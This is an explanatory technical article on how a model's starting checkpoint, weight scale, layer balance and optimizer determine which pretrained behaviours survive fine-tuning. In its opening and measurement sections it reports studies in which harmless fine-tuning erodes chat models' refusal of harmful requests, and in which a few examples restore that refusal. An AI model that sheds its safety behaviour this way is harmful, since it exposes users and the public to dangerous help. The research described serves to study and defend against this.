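# How the starting point of fine-tuning determines which pretrained behaviors survive

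## What fine-tuning starts from and what it can change

Fine-tuning means further training a neural network that is already trained, usually on far fewer examples and for a narrower purpose. For example, a company might fine-tune a general chat model on its customers' questions. The network already has facts, grammar and skills, along with habits such as declining to help with a crime. Fine-tuning leaves only some of these intact, and it is often hard to predict which.

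Refusal of harmful requests is the best-known example of a behavior that fine-tuning can erode. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early report of this happening after harmless training, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They took Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta that refused nearly every harmful request, and fine-tuned it for one pass, at the officially recommended settings, on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They then gave the model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst score rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service, it rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Researchers call this benign fine-tuning because the data contain nothing harmful and nobody intends to weaken the model's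 safety.

Later models show the same effect. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 Alpaca examples, and the share of harmful requests it answered unsafely rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. That figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because Guo and colleagues made five passes over the data at a higher learning rate and counted every unsafe answer, not only the worst. The effect does not seem to depend much on the choice of data. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, saw unsafe answers increase after training on school mathematics, sentiment labelling and code. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that models of up to 32 billion weights became more harmful after one pass over Dolly, another everyday instruction set.

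### Weights, loss and the stages of training

A language model has billions of weights, which are the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Training begins by measuring the loss, a number that represents how badly the model does on some examples with its current weights. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word), so a confident wrong prediction produces a high loss.

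Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient, ∇L(θ), lists how steeply the loss L rises with each weight in the full set θ, and every step moves the weights the other way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The factor η is the learning rate. If a single weight starts at 3 and the loss is (θ − 1)², the slope is 4, so with η = 0.1 the weight moves to 2.6. The next slope is 3.2, and the weight moves to 2.28. It keeps approaching 1, where the loss is zero. A larger η gets there in fewer, coarser steps, which in a large network disturb other behaviors. Qi and colleagues found that larger learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples averaged into each step) generally reduced safety more.

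Pretraining starts from random weights and runs this procedure over an enormous body of text, with the next token as the target. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, using example answers and human judgments about which of two answers is better. Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests during this stage. Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on someone else's data, starting from the finished weights. The loss is now computed only on the new examples, so if they include no harmful requests, it doesn't measure whether the model still refuses such requests.

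### Singular values and low-rank changes

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into simple pieces, ordered by strength. Take the matrix W with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). Given the input (1, 1), it returns (4, 4), which is four times as long. Given (1, −1), it returns (2, −2), which is twice as long. The two stretching factors, 4 and 2, are the singular values of W, and W is the sum of two pieces:

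- the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), which turns (1, 1) into (4, 4) and (1, −1) into zero;
- the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which turns (1, −1) into (2, −2) and (1, 1) into zero.

Any matrix splits this way into perpendicular input directions, each with its own strength and output direction. In the example, the input and output directions coincide, which is a special case. A matrix's rank is its number of nonzero strengths. W has rank 2, and keeping only its stronger piece gives the closest rank-1 matrix.

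The same analysis applies to the change that fine-tuning makes, the final matrix minus the initial one. If that change has low rank, it alters the response to only a few input directions. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a widely used training method based on the guess that useful changes have low rank. The method freezes the pretrained matrix W and trains an addition BA, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx. A has only r rows and B only r columns, so the rank of BA is at most r. In the small example, suppose r = 1, A is the row (1, 1) and B is the column (1, 0). The adapted matrix W + BA then has rows (4, 2) and (1, 3). It turns (1, 1) into (6, 4) instead of (4, 4), but it still turns (1, −1) into (2, −2), as W did. A pretrained behavior that depended only on the direction (1, −1) would be unaffected.

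In a real model, full fine-tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can change all of its roughly 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 LoRA adapter for the same matrix has about 131,000. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reviews experiments in which models tuned with LoRA stayed closer to their pretrained knowledge, while full fine-tuning fit the new data more tightly.

### Four meanings of "starting point"

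Papers use "initialization" and "starting point" for at least four different things, and a result about one may not apply to another.

The most obvious starting point is the checkpoint, the full set of trained weights from which the run begins. Two checkpoints may have had different amounts of pretraining, or different safety training, and still look equally capable and safe when fine-tuning starts.

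Theorists more often use "starting point" to mean the scale of the weights and their balance across layers. For example, a network with one weight in each of two layers has the output v × w × x. It computes 4x both when w = 2 and v = 2 and when w = 4 and v = 1, so no test of the outputs can tell the two versions apart. But gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the other, so both weights move equally in the first version, while v moves four times as far as w in the second. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) define an absolute scale (the overall size of the initial weights) and a relative scale (the difference between layers) in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*. Both are set before pretraining. In their simplified networks, the relative scale doesn't affect which solution pretraining finds, but it does affect what fine-tuning learns afterwards.

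Fine-tuning sometimes adds a new output layer. A network trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories, for example, needs a different final layer to sort X-rays into five. That layer's weights were not pretrained, so someone has to choose their starting values. Fine-tuned chat models mostly don't need a new layer, because their outputs still come from the same set of tokens.

LoRA adds new weight matrices, A and B, which need initial values. Hu and colleagues fill A with random numbers and B with zeros, so the product BA is zero and the model's first outputs are exactly those of the checkpoint. The choice of A still matters because the gradient for A is zero while B is zero. The first step therefore changes only B, and the random A determines which input directions that step can act on. Other initializations start A and B from directions already present in the model.

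### Retention and reuse

For a behavior to survive has a definite meaning only relative to a test. Fix a starting checkpoint, a set of test inputs that the fine-tuning data do not contain, and a rule that marks each answer as showing the behavior or not. The behavior survives to the extent that the inputs marked "yes" before fine-tuning are still marked "yes" after it:

retention = (inputs marked yes both before and after) ÷ (inputs marked yes before)

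Before Guo and colleagues fine-tuned it, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave safe answers to 93.8% of the harmful requests. Afterwards it gave safe answers to 24.6%, so its retention was at most 26%. Alssum and colleagues state the aim of retaining safe behavior in terms of loss, which should be about equal on the safety data before and after the user's fine-tuning.

Reusing a pretrained feature is different from retaining an old ability. A feature is a pattern in the input that the network has learned to represent internally, and fine-tuning reuses it when it helps with the new task. Anguita and colleagues judge reuse by error on the new task, which suits their purpose but doesn't measure performance on the old one. A network can rely on its pretrained features so heavily that fine-tuning alters them to fit the new task and the network fails at the old one. An old ability can also survive unchanged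 because the new task doesn't use it. Papers that praise a starting point for "preserving pretrained features" often mean reuse, which doesn't establish that a behavior such as refusal has been retained.

### Lost behavior and lost representation

A network can lose a behavior while keeping all the information needed to produce it. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi et al., 2022) gives the example of shuffling the features that feed the output layer without changing the output layer. The network then fails completely because each output weight multiplies the wrong feature, but the features still contain the same information.

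Researchers use linear probes to look past a network's output. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a frozen network's internal activations to test whether they contain particular information. The drop in probe accuracy between two checkpoints measures how much of that information the representation has lost. Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, applied this method to a small image network that learned ten tasks in a row. The network's accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to zero, which is worse than guessing among that task's ten classes and suggests that the output layer had stopped choosing the old labels. A probe on the last block of layers still scored 46.8%, down from 61.6%. Probes on the two earliest blocks did slightly better than before.

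A probe learns from fresh labelled examples and may need only decent general-purpose features, so high probe accuracy on an old task doesn't prove that the network kept its knowledge of that task. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) repeats an experiment in which probe accuracy for a task soon fell back to its level before the network had trained on that task. On that evidence, the baseline for probe accuracy should be its level on a network that never learned the task, not zero. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) finds that some of the old task was hidden and some was lost. A linear realignment of the drifted features recovered most of the old accuracy but, for nearly every training method compared, not all of it.

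Language models show the same mixture. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on facts about invented people. The model's recall of facts it already knew dropped sharply, recovered as training continued on the new facts alone, and then slowly declined. They also split the change in each weight matrix by singular value decomposition and subtracted the strongest component. This largely removed the collapse, whereas subtracting a random component of the same size had no effect. Most of the missing facts were therefore still in the model, hidden by a single shared direction in each matrix. The study used only one small model, and recall did not recover during training when the new facts concerned real products. Still, we cannot determine whether a fact is hidden or erased by testing recall at only one point in training.

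### How to measure survival

Researchers usually measure refusal by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A judge, normally another language model, scores the responses. A low ASR is ambiguous because a model too damaged to give a useful answer also gets a low ASR. When Guo and colleagues raised the number of examples from 100 to 5,000, ASR fell from 75.4% to 71.2%. This was hardly a return of caution, since accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had fallen to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

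Accuracy on old tasks should therefore be reported alongside ASR, though its average can also mislead. If a model forgets a fifth of its facts and learns as many new ones, its average stays the same. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) compares answers question by question, counts those that went from right to wrong, and corrects for guessing. By the paper's formula, if a model scores 60% on four-option questions, about 13 of those points come from lucky guesses. If it scores 50% after training, about 7 points of apparent forgetting are lucky guesses that became wrong ones.

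Another measure of how much of a behavior survives is the number of examples needed to restore it. Guo and colleagues returned ASR to zero with ten safety examples after the 100-example run, and with fifty after the 5,000-example run. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) restores refusal with a single example, even in models that others had trained on harmful answers, and which model wrote the example makes little difference. One refusal cannot teach a whole safety policy, so most of what the model needs must still be there. It is less clear that this comes from safety training, since pretraining alone may teach a model what counts as harmful. The fair comparison is the number of examples a model with no safety training would need.

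*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using invented biographies. The model first learned to answer questions about 100,000 fictitious people. When it was then trained on new people, its accuracy on the old ones fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. The researchers briefly retrained it on half of the old people and tested it on the other half, whose answers the retraining data could not have supplied. Even after the model had finished training on the new people, this procedure recovered about 96% of those answers.

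With survival defined and measurable, two questions remain. The first is whether anyone can predict from the starting point alone which behaviors will survive. The second is whether a developer can choose the starting point so that a particular behavior, such as refusal, survives. The second question matters in practice because a developer who releases a model's weights controls only the starting checkpoint, not the data, learning rate or number of steps used in later fine-tuning.

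## Why gradient descent keeps what the new data do not test

A large network has far more weights than fine-tuning examples, so many settings of the weights fit the new data equally well. These settings can differ in all other behavior, including whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Gradient descent tends to reach some of them rather than others, and researchers call this tendency implicit regularization because no term in the loss expresses it. In fine-tuning, gradient descent roughly favors solutions close to the starting weights. For a linear model this is exactly true, and the proof takes a few lines.

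### The nearest solution in a linear model

Suppose a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so that its output is w · x. If the loss is half the squared error, summed over the training examples, the gradient is

∇L(w) = Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

where yᵢ is the correct output for input xᵢ. Each term is the error on one example times that example's input. Every step therefore moves the weights along some combination of the training inputs, and so does the sum of all the steps. If a direction is orthogonal (at right angles) to every training input, the weights never move along it, however long training lasts.

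Now suppose that training starts at w₀ and reaches zero error at w∞, and let w′ be any other weights that fit the data. Since w′ and w∞ give the same outputs on the training inputs, the difference between them is orthogonal to all of those inputs. The difference between w∞ and w₀ is a combination of the training inputs. The two differences are therefore at right angles, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

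‖w′ − w₀‖² = ‖w′ − w∞‖² + ‖w∞ − w₀‖²

So w′ is farther from the start than w∞ is, and gradient descent has found the nearest solution.

A linear model with two weights illustrates this. The weights start at (2, 1), and the model trains on the single input (1, 1), whose correct output is 1. Its first output is 3, an error of 2. With a learning rate of 0.25, the weights move to (1.5, 0.5), then to (1.25, 0.25), and they approach (1, 0). Any weights that add up to 1 would fit, and (1, 0) is the closest such pair to (2, 1). Training from (0, 0) instead ends at (0.5, 0.5).

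| Input | Output at (2, 1) | After fine-tuning from (2, 1) | After training from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the training input | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1), orthogonal to it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0), partly overlapping | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The orthogonal input (1, −1) keeps its old output exactly, so its output after fine-tuning depends only on the starting point. The input (1, 0) is half (1, 1) plus half (1, −1), so the new data change the part of its output that comes from (1, 1) and leave the rest as it was. Gradient descent preserves old mistakes in untested directions as well as old skills.

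### Penalizing distance from the start

Many training runs add weight decay, a penalty of (α/2)‖w‖² that pulls every weight toward zero, and this removes the guarantee. In the example, the gradient from the new data has no component along (1, −1), so only the penalty changes the weights in that direction. If training continues to convergence, both weights end at 1/(2 + α) wherever they started, and the output on (1, −1) falls to zero. This happens slowly when the decay is weak. At α = 0.01 and the same learning rate, that output takes about 280 steps to halve, while the error on the new example halves in one.

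In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a network first learned to reproduce a whole image and then trained on parts of it. Weight decay during the second stage made forgetting worse, probably because, according to the paper, the easiest way to shrink the weights is to degrade the network's reproduction of the part that is not currently in training.

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, proposed pulling the weights toward their starting values instead. Their penalty, L2-SP (for "starting point"), is

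(α/2)‖w − w₀‖²

In the example with α = 2, the weights stop at (1.5, 0.5). The output on the new input is 2, halfway between its old value and the correct one, and the output on (1, −1) is still 1. More generally, along a direction in which the new loss has curvature λ, the weights move a fraction λ/(λ + α) of the way from the start to the new optimum. Where λ is zero, they don't move, but plain gradient descent wouldn't have moved them either. At least in a linear model, the explicit penalty only adds a limit on movement in the directions that the new data do test.

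Li and colleagues tested L2-SP on ResNet-101, an image classifier. A version pretrained to recognize 365 kinds of scene had 54.7% accuracy on that task. Fine-tuning it on 67 kinds of indoor scene with ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, lowered that accuracy by 24.1 points. Fine-tuning with L2-SP lowered it by 5.3 points and gave higher accuracy on the new task, 84.2% against 79.6%. Scaling the penalty on each weight by its estimated importance to the old task reduced the drop only slightly further, to 4.9 points. These figures don't compare L2-SP with fine-tuning without a penalty, so some of the improvement may come from removing a harmful pull toward zero.

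A similar penalty did much less for language models. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on new facts and tested it on facts it had already learned. They penalized distance from a snapshot taken early in fine-tuning, rather than from the pretrained weights. The model still lost about 10 points of accuracy on the old facts, as it did with no penalty, and a stronger penalty helped only by stopping it from learning the new ones. Penalizing changes in the model's outputs worked far better, cutting the loss of accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2 in their main experiment. Weight changes of equal size can have very different effects on a model's outputs, but a distance penalty treats them the same.

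### When the old task resembles the new one

Keeping the old weights in untested directions can help or hurt the new task. *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson, 2021) shows that, for a linear model that has learned the old task perfectly, the error on the new task depends only on how the two tasks differ in the directions that the training sample missed, weighted by how much real inputs vary in those directions. The overall distance between the tasks is therefore a poor predictor of that error.

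They simulated pairs of tasks with 1,000 input dimensions, whose inputs varied strongly along 50 directions and weakly along the rest. When the tasks differed only along the 50 strong directions, the error fell to zero with well under 1,000 examples, because almost any sample reveals such a difference. Differences of the same total size along the weak directions took longer to correct. They also fine-tuned models from one pair of handwritten digits to another, for example from telling 2 from 3 to telling 5 from 6. With 15 examples, their measure correlated more strongly with accuracy across the task pairs (R² = 0.89) than plain distance did (R² = 0.68). The slower correction along weak directions also means that an old behavior is most likely to survive in directions along which the new inputs hardly vary, even where the new task would benefit from a change.

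In *Features are fate*, Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024) calculate how similar two tasks must be for fine-tuning to beat training from scratch in deep linear networks, which stack several layers but still compute a linear function. Suppose each task has a correct weight vector of length 1, with an angle θ between the two. A sample of n random examples in d dimensions, with n smaller than d, leaves a share 1 − n/d of the directions untested. In those directions, a fine-tuned network still has the old task's weights, and its squared error is that share times 2 − 2 cos θ. A network trained from scratch has weights of zero there, so its squared error equals the share itself. Noise in the data adds the same amount to both errors. Fine-tuning therefore gives a lower error only if cos θ is above ½, which means an angle of less than 60 degrees. Once n exceeds d, the examples test every direction,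 so the solution is unique and the starting point makes no difference.

Tahir and colleagues also prove that statistical distances between the old and new datasets can fail to predict whether pretraining helps. They argue for measuring similarity by the features the network has learned. Both papers measure reuse rather than retention. Tahir and colleagues' experiments with nonlinear networks also retrained only the output layer, so they don't show whether the 60-degree threshold holds when such networks are fully fine-tuned.

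### Distance in a two-layer network

The guarantee weakens once the network has a second layer, even if its output is still a linear function of the input. The part of the first layer orthogonal to the new data still never changes, but the later layers do, and every input passes through them. Shachaf and colleagues show that the untested part of the solution keeps its direction but changes in size. In the example above, the output on (1, −1) stayed at 1 with one layer. Their formula, which assumes balanced layers, gives an output of about 0.61 with two layers, approaching 0.33 as the number of layers grows. The output shrinks because the new task requires smaller outputs.

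Theorists often study a simpler case, the two-layer diagonal linear network. Each input has its own pair of weights, u and v, and the model multiplies the input by their product, β = uv. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, so β changes quickly when both weights are large and barely moves when both are near zero. If the coefficients start at (2, 1), with u and v equal in size for each input, training shrinks them to (2/3, 1/3). This preserves their ratio instead of their difference, and the output on (1, −1) is again 0.33.

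This is still the nearest solution under a different measure of distance, called a Bregman divergence. Take a bowl-shaped function φ, draw the plane that touches it at the starting point β⁰, and measure how far φ has risen above that plane at β:

D(β, β⁰) = φ(β) − φ(β⁰) − ∇φ(β⁰) · (β − β⁰)

If φ is ½‖β‖², this is half the ordinary squared distance, which gives the linear result again. For a diagonal network, the curvature of φ in each coordinate is 1/(2√(β² + μ²)), where μ measures the imbalance between the layers. When μ is small, the curvature is very large near β = 0 and small elsewhere. The penalty is therefore large for making a zero coefficient nonzero and small for resizing an existing one.

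Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, work out what this means for a pretrained network. In their problem only s of d possible inputs matter for the new task, and pretraining has already given some inputs nonzero coefficients. They let μ shrink toward zero while keeping the pretrained coefficients fixed. Apart from smaller terms, the divergence then becomes

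R(β) = Σ |βⱼ| over new coordinates + Σ (|βᵢ| − sign(βᵢ⁰) βᵢ) over inherited ones

The penalty on a new coefficient equals its size. An inherited coefficient has no penalty if it keeps its sign, but a penalty of twice its new size if its sign flips. For example, a coefficient that starts at 2 can move to 50, to 0.1 or even to zero without penalty, while moving to −1 gives a penalty of 2. Fine-tuning therefore favors reusing inherited features, but it doesn't keep them at the strengths the old task needed, so the model can still fail at that task.

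The benefit for the new task is that it needs less data. Declèves and colleagues prove that, without noise, fine-tuning recovers the correct coefficients from about s + m log d examples, up to a constant factor, if pretraining supplied no irrelevant coordinates. Here m counts the relevant coordinates that are missing or have the wrong sign. Only these coordinates require a search through all d inputs, which adds the factor of log d. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs matter and pretraining has correctly found 90 of them. The expression comes to about 190, against about 1,020 if pretraining had found none.

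When the data are noisy, it matters when training stops, because a network that fits them perfectly has also fitted the noise. In the limit studied, training proceeds in jumps. The coefficients stay constant while pressure builds on the inactive coordinates, until one switches on and the rest readjust. With enough examples and a strong enough signal, all the missing relevant coordinates switch on before any new irrelevant one does, so there is a good time to stop. In one simulation with 300 coordinates, 40 of them relevant, the error on fresh data was lowest after 33 jumps. By the end of the run, the error was more than 2,000 times higher and 297 coordinates were active.

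Stopping early doesn't remove irrelevant coordinates that were active from the start, which Declèves and colleagues call inherited false positives. These coordinates incur no penalty while they keep their sign, and with noisy data a larger sample does not in general guarantee their removal. Weighted Lasso, an older statistical method that puts a reduced but nonzero penalty on inherited coordinates, can remove them. However, such a coordinate may be a feature that is needed for the old task but not the new one, so its persistence could be welcome. The proofs assume statistically independent Gaussian inputs and, where there is noise, layers whose imbalance has shrunk to zero.

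### Do language models meet the conditions?

The linear argument guarantees a behavior's complete survival only if the behavior is orthogonal to the new data, the network behaves almost linearly, and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into steps) is plain gradient descent. Qi and colleagues found that refusal declines after training on harmless instructions, so at least one of these conditions must not hold for refusal.

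Kaplan and colleagues tested the role of overlap directly by teaching Qwen 2.5-1.5B the countries of invented places. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. After a million facts with realistic names, the model's accuracy on facts it already knew had dropped by 39 points, compared with at most 4 points after a million facts with random identifiers. Intermediate names produced drops between these two. With 10,000 facts of each kind, the model forgot more when the new names were closer to real cities in its internal representations before training. The drops were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, from the least similar names to the most similar.

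Their explanation has the same form as the linear example. They treat the model's store of facts as one large matrix that links an internal representation of each subject to an answer. A training step on a new fact then changes the answer to an old one in proportion to the inner product of the two subjects' representations, which is zero if they are orthogonal. The linear gradient is also proportional to the error, so examples that a model already gets right should hardly change it. Consistent with this, training only on facts the model already knew caused no decline in the others. Overlap can therefore be used to predict, before training, which facts are most at risk, but this requires the new data as well as the starting checkpoint.

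The near-linearity condition is harder to check. In a linear model trained to convergence, any learning rate low enough to be stable leads to the same endpoint. But in language models the rate matters. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) finds that low rates in fine-tuning implicitly regularize the model toward the base model's features and abilities. Either those runs stop before convergence, or the features change during training, in which case the directions orthogonal to the new data change too. The neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one input affects the output on another, offers a way to measure these changes.

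The third condition almost always fails, because language models usually train with AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight by the size of that weight's recent gradients. In a simplified form of this method, every weight moves by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. Suppose the weights start at (2, 1) and the new example is (3, 1) with a correct output of 3. Gradient descent ends at (0.8, 0.6), and the output on the orthogonal input (1, −3) stays at −1. The sign method ends at (1, 0), and that output changes to 1. The sign method's steps do not follow the training inputs, so they can change the output even on an orthogonal input.

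In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) found that, at equal performance on the new task, stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the usual version of gradient descent, which works on small batches) lost much more of a model's original language ability than AdamW did. They pretrained small GPT-2 models with AdamW or with Muon, a newer optimizer whose updates have nearly full rank, then fine-tuned them on mathematics, instructions or code at a range of learning rates. The optimizer used in pretraining always gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting. AdamW also gave the best trade-off on Llama-2-7B, which Meta had pretrained with it.

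Liu and colleagues approximate the damage in each layer by the average of ½‖ΔW x‖², where ΔW is the change in the layer's weights and x runs over its inputs on the pretraining text. If the new data and the old text are orthogonal, gradient descent makes this average zero. If they overlap heavily, as ordinary language surely does, the damage depends on how strongly the update acts on the old inputs, and therefore on the shape that the pretraining optimizer gave them. Models pretrained with AdamW have sparser internal activations than those pretrained with Muon. Under the paper's theory, which rests on strong simplifying assumptions, updates from the same family of optimizers used in pretraining disturb these activations least. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that the ranking of optimizers also changes with the amount of pretraining, with Muon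 giving the better trade-off after a small amount and AdamW after a large amount.

The results in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) seem to point the other way, because they show that SGD can keep more of its starting point than Adam does. Das and colleagues trained image classifiers from random weights of different overall sizes. With SGD at a low learning rate, accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% to 58.6% depending on the starting size, although every network fitted its training images almost perfectly. With Adam, AdamW or Muon, the range was only 4 to 5 points. SGD also lost its dependence on the starting size when they combined a higher learning rate with weight decay. But Das and colleagues varied the size of random weights and measured accuracy on the task being trained, while Liu and colleagues measured what became of an old ability.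 An old ability can disappear even when the weights still clearly show where they started.

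## How weight scale and layer balance decide which features are reused

The size of a network's weights influences how much fine-tuning changes its features. A network with large weights can reach a new output by adjusting each of them slightly, which leaves its features almost unchanged. Small weights have to change by a large factor, and the features change with them.

### Lazy and rich training

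The diagonal linear network shows this clearly if each input has two pairs of weights, one that adds to the output and one that subtracts from it. The coefficient of an input is then

β = v⁺w⁺ − v⁻w⁻

where w⁺ and w⁻ belong to the first layer and v⁺ and v⁻ to the second. When all four weights start equal, the coefficient starts at zero, whatever their size. Suppose they start at 10 and training has to raise β to 1. The positive pair ends at about 10.025 and the negative pair at about 9.975, so each weight has changed by 0.25%. If they start at 0.1, the positive pair ends at about 1 and the negative pair at about 0.01, a tenfold change in each.

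Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019) called training "lazy" when the weights barely move and the network behaves like a linear model on fixed features. Training is "rich" when the features change to suit the task. Which of the two occurs depends on more than weight size. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (2024) reports that features in very wide networks can change noticeably only if the network's outputs start small.

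The two regimes also lead to different solutions. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (Lippl and Lindsey, 2023) builds on a 2020 result by Woodworth and colleagues about diagonal networks trained to zero error. When the starting weights are large, such a network reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which draws on many inputs. When they are small, it reaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which is usually sparse, meaning most coefficients are zero. This happens because a coefficient that gets ahead grows faster still and fits the data before the others have moved.

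### Three ways to fit one example

There is a third possibility for a pretrained network. Suppose pretraining left a feature of size 1 for the first input and one of size 0.1 for the second, and the fine-tuning data consist of one example, x = (1, 2), with the correct output 1. Any coefficients with β₁ + 2β₂ = 1 fit this example.

The smallest sum of absolute values is at (0, 0.5), because the second input is twice as large and a smaller coefficient on it does the job. The smallest sum of squares is at (0.2, 0.4), in proportion to the inputs. Neither solution depends on pretraining. But if each square is divided by the size of the pretrained feature, the quantity to minimize is

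β₁²/1 + β₂²/0.1

and the solution is about (0.71, 0.14). The network now relies mainly on the first input, although it is the weaker one in the new example, because pretraining made its feature ten times larger.

### From starting weights to a penalty

Anguita and colleagues worked out which of these solutions fine-tuning approaches. They use the diagonal network above, and both pairs of weights start with the same first-layer weight w and the same second-layer weight v. Three numbers describe the initialization:

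- The absolute scale before pretraining is c = w² + v².
- The relative scale before pretraining is λ = (w² − v²)/c. It runs from −1, when all the weight is in the second layer, to 1, when it is all in the first.
- The readout scale, γ, is the size of the second-layer weights at the start of fine-tuning.

The researchers first train the network to zero error on the old task, using gradient descent with very small steps. They then reset it by replacing both first-layer weights for each input with their sum, and every second-layer weight with γ. The pairs cancel, so the network outputs zero for every input, but its first layer still encodes which inputs mattered. Lippl and Lindsey had used nearly the same procedure, though only for networks that begin pretraining with infinitesimally small weights. The extension to unequal layers relies on 2021 work by Azulay and colleagues, which found quantities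 that stay constant throughout training and so link the initial weights to the final ones.

If fine-tuning then reaches zero error, it ends at the solution with the smallest total penalty, where the penalty on each coefficient β is

q(β) = (√k/4) × [1 − √(1 + 4β²/k) + (2β/√k) arcsinh(2β/√k)]

Every input has its own value of k, which depends on the coefficient b that pretraining gave it:

√k = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + b²/c²)) + γ²

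The paper's own proof gives 2γ² as the last term, a slip that doesn't affect the regimes.

When |β| is small compared with √k, the penalty is approximately quadratic, β²/(2√k), and favors inputs with large √k. When |β| is much larger than √k, the penalty grows almost in proportion to |β| and favors sparse solutions. If c is tiny and γ is zero, √k is about 2(1 + λ)|b|, so it grows in proportion to |b|. If c or γ is very large, b hardly affects √k, and √k is about the same for all inputs.

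Putting the example into these formulas, with c close to zero, gives the following:

| Starting values | Coefficients after fine-tuning | Closest simple penalty |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, γ = 0 | (0.70, 0.15) | squares weighted by pretraining |
| λ = 0, γ = 0 | (0.67, 0.16) | squares weighted by pretraining |
| λ = −0.99, γ = 0 | (0.15, 0.43) | between weighted squares and absolute values |
| λ = −0.9999, γ = 0 | (0.02, 0.49) | absolute values |
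| λ = 0, γ = 10 | (0.20, 0.40) | plain squares |

The network computes the same function after pretraining in every row. The rows differ in how the weights were initialized before pretraining or in what happened to the second layer afterwards.

Anguita and colleagues distinguish four regimes. Fine-tuning is rich and independent of pretraining when it approaches the absolute-value solution, lazy and dependent on pretraining when it approaches the weighted-squares solution, and lazy and independent of pretraining when it approaches the plain-squares solution. In the fourth regime, which lies between these extremes and includes the row for λ = −0.99, fine-tuning favors sparse solutions but still gives some preference to inherited features. If both pretrained features had size 1, that row would be (0.05, 0.48), so the first input's larger feature has roughly tripled its coefficient.

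In the plain-squares regime, a very large c makes pretraining itself lazy, so the first-layer weights barely move and retain almost no information about the old task. The network may therefore have no features to reuse in fine-tuning, even if it learned the old task perfectly.

The effect of λ is harder to interpret. Anguita and colleagues explain it by the size of the first layer, which a negative λ makes small relative to the second. This explanation works when c is large enough. But training conserves the difference w² − v² within each pair at λc, so when c is close to zero, the two layers finish pretraining almost equal in size whatever λ was. In that case, the effect comes from the reset. With λ near −1, the first-layer weights of the two pairs end up with opposite signs, and adding them together cancels most of what they had learned. Ordinary networks don't have paired weights that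 are added together before fine-tuning, so this part of the theory may not carry over.

### Why full reuse and full sparsity exclude each other

Ideally, fine-tuning would rely heavily on the pretrained features and also pick out the few that the new task needs. Anguita and colleagues use two measures that Lippl and Lindsey introduced to show that no choice of starting values fully achieves both.

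The ℓ-order is the percentage by which the penalty on a coefficient rises when the coefficient grows by 1%, so it is 1 for an absolute-value penalty and 2 for a squared one. Pretraining dependence is the percentage by which the penalty changes when the pretrained feature is 1% larger. It is −1 if doubling the feature halves the penalty, and 0 if pretraining doesn't affect the penalty. The ideal combination would be an ℓ-order of 1 and a pretraining dependence of −1.

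The formula for q rules this out. Doubling both β and √k doubles the penalty, so the percentage effects of β and √k must add up to 1. If the ℓ-order is 1, the effect of √k is therefore zero, and so is the effect of pretraining, which influences the penalty only through √k. A dependence of −1 requires an ℓ-order of 2.

In the case Lippl and Lindsey studied, the two measures always add up to 1, which they call a conservation law. For the wider range of starting values, the sum lies between 1 and 2, because c and γ can weaken the link between the pretrained feature and √k. Some starting points are therefore worse than others, with little sparsity and little reuse.

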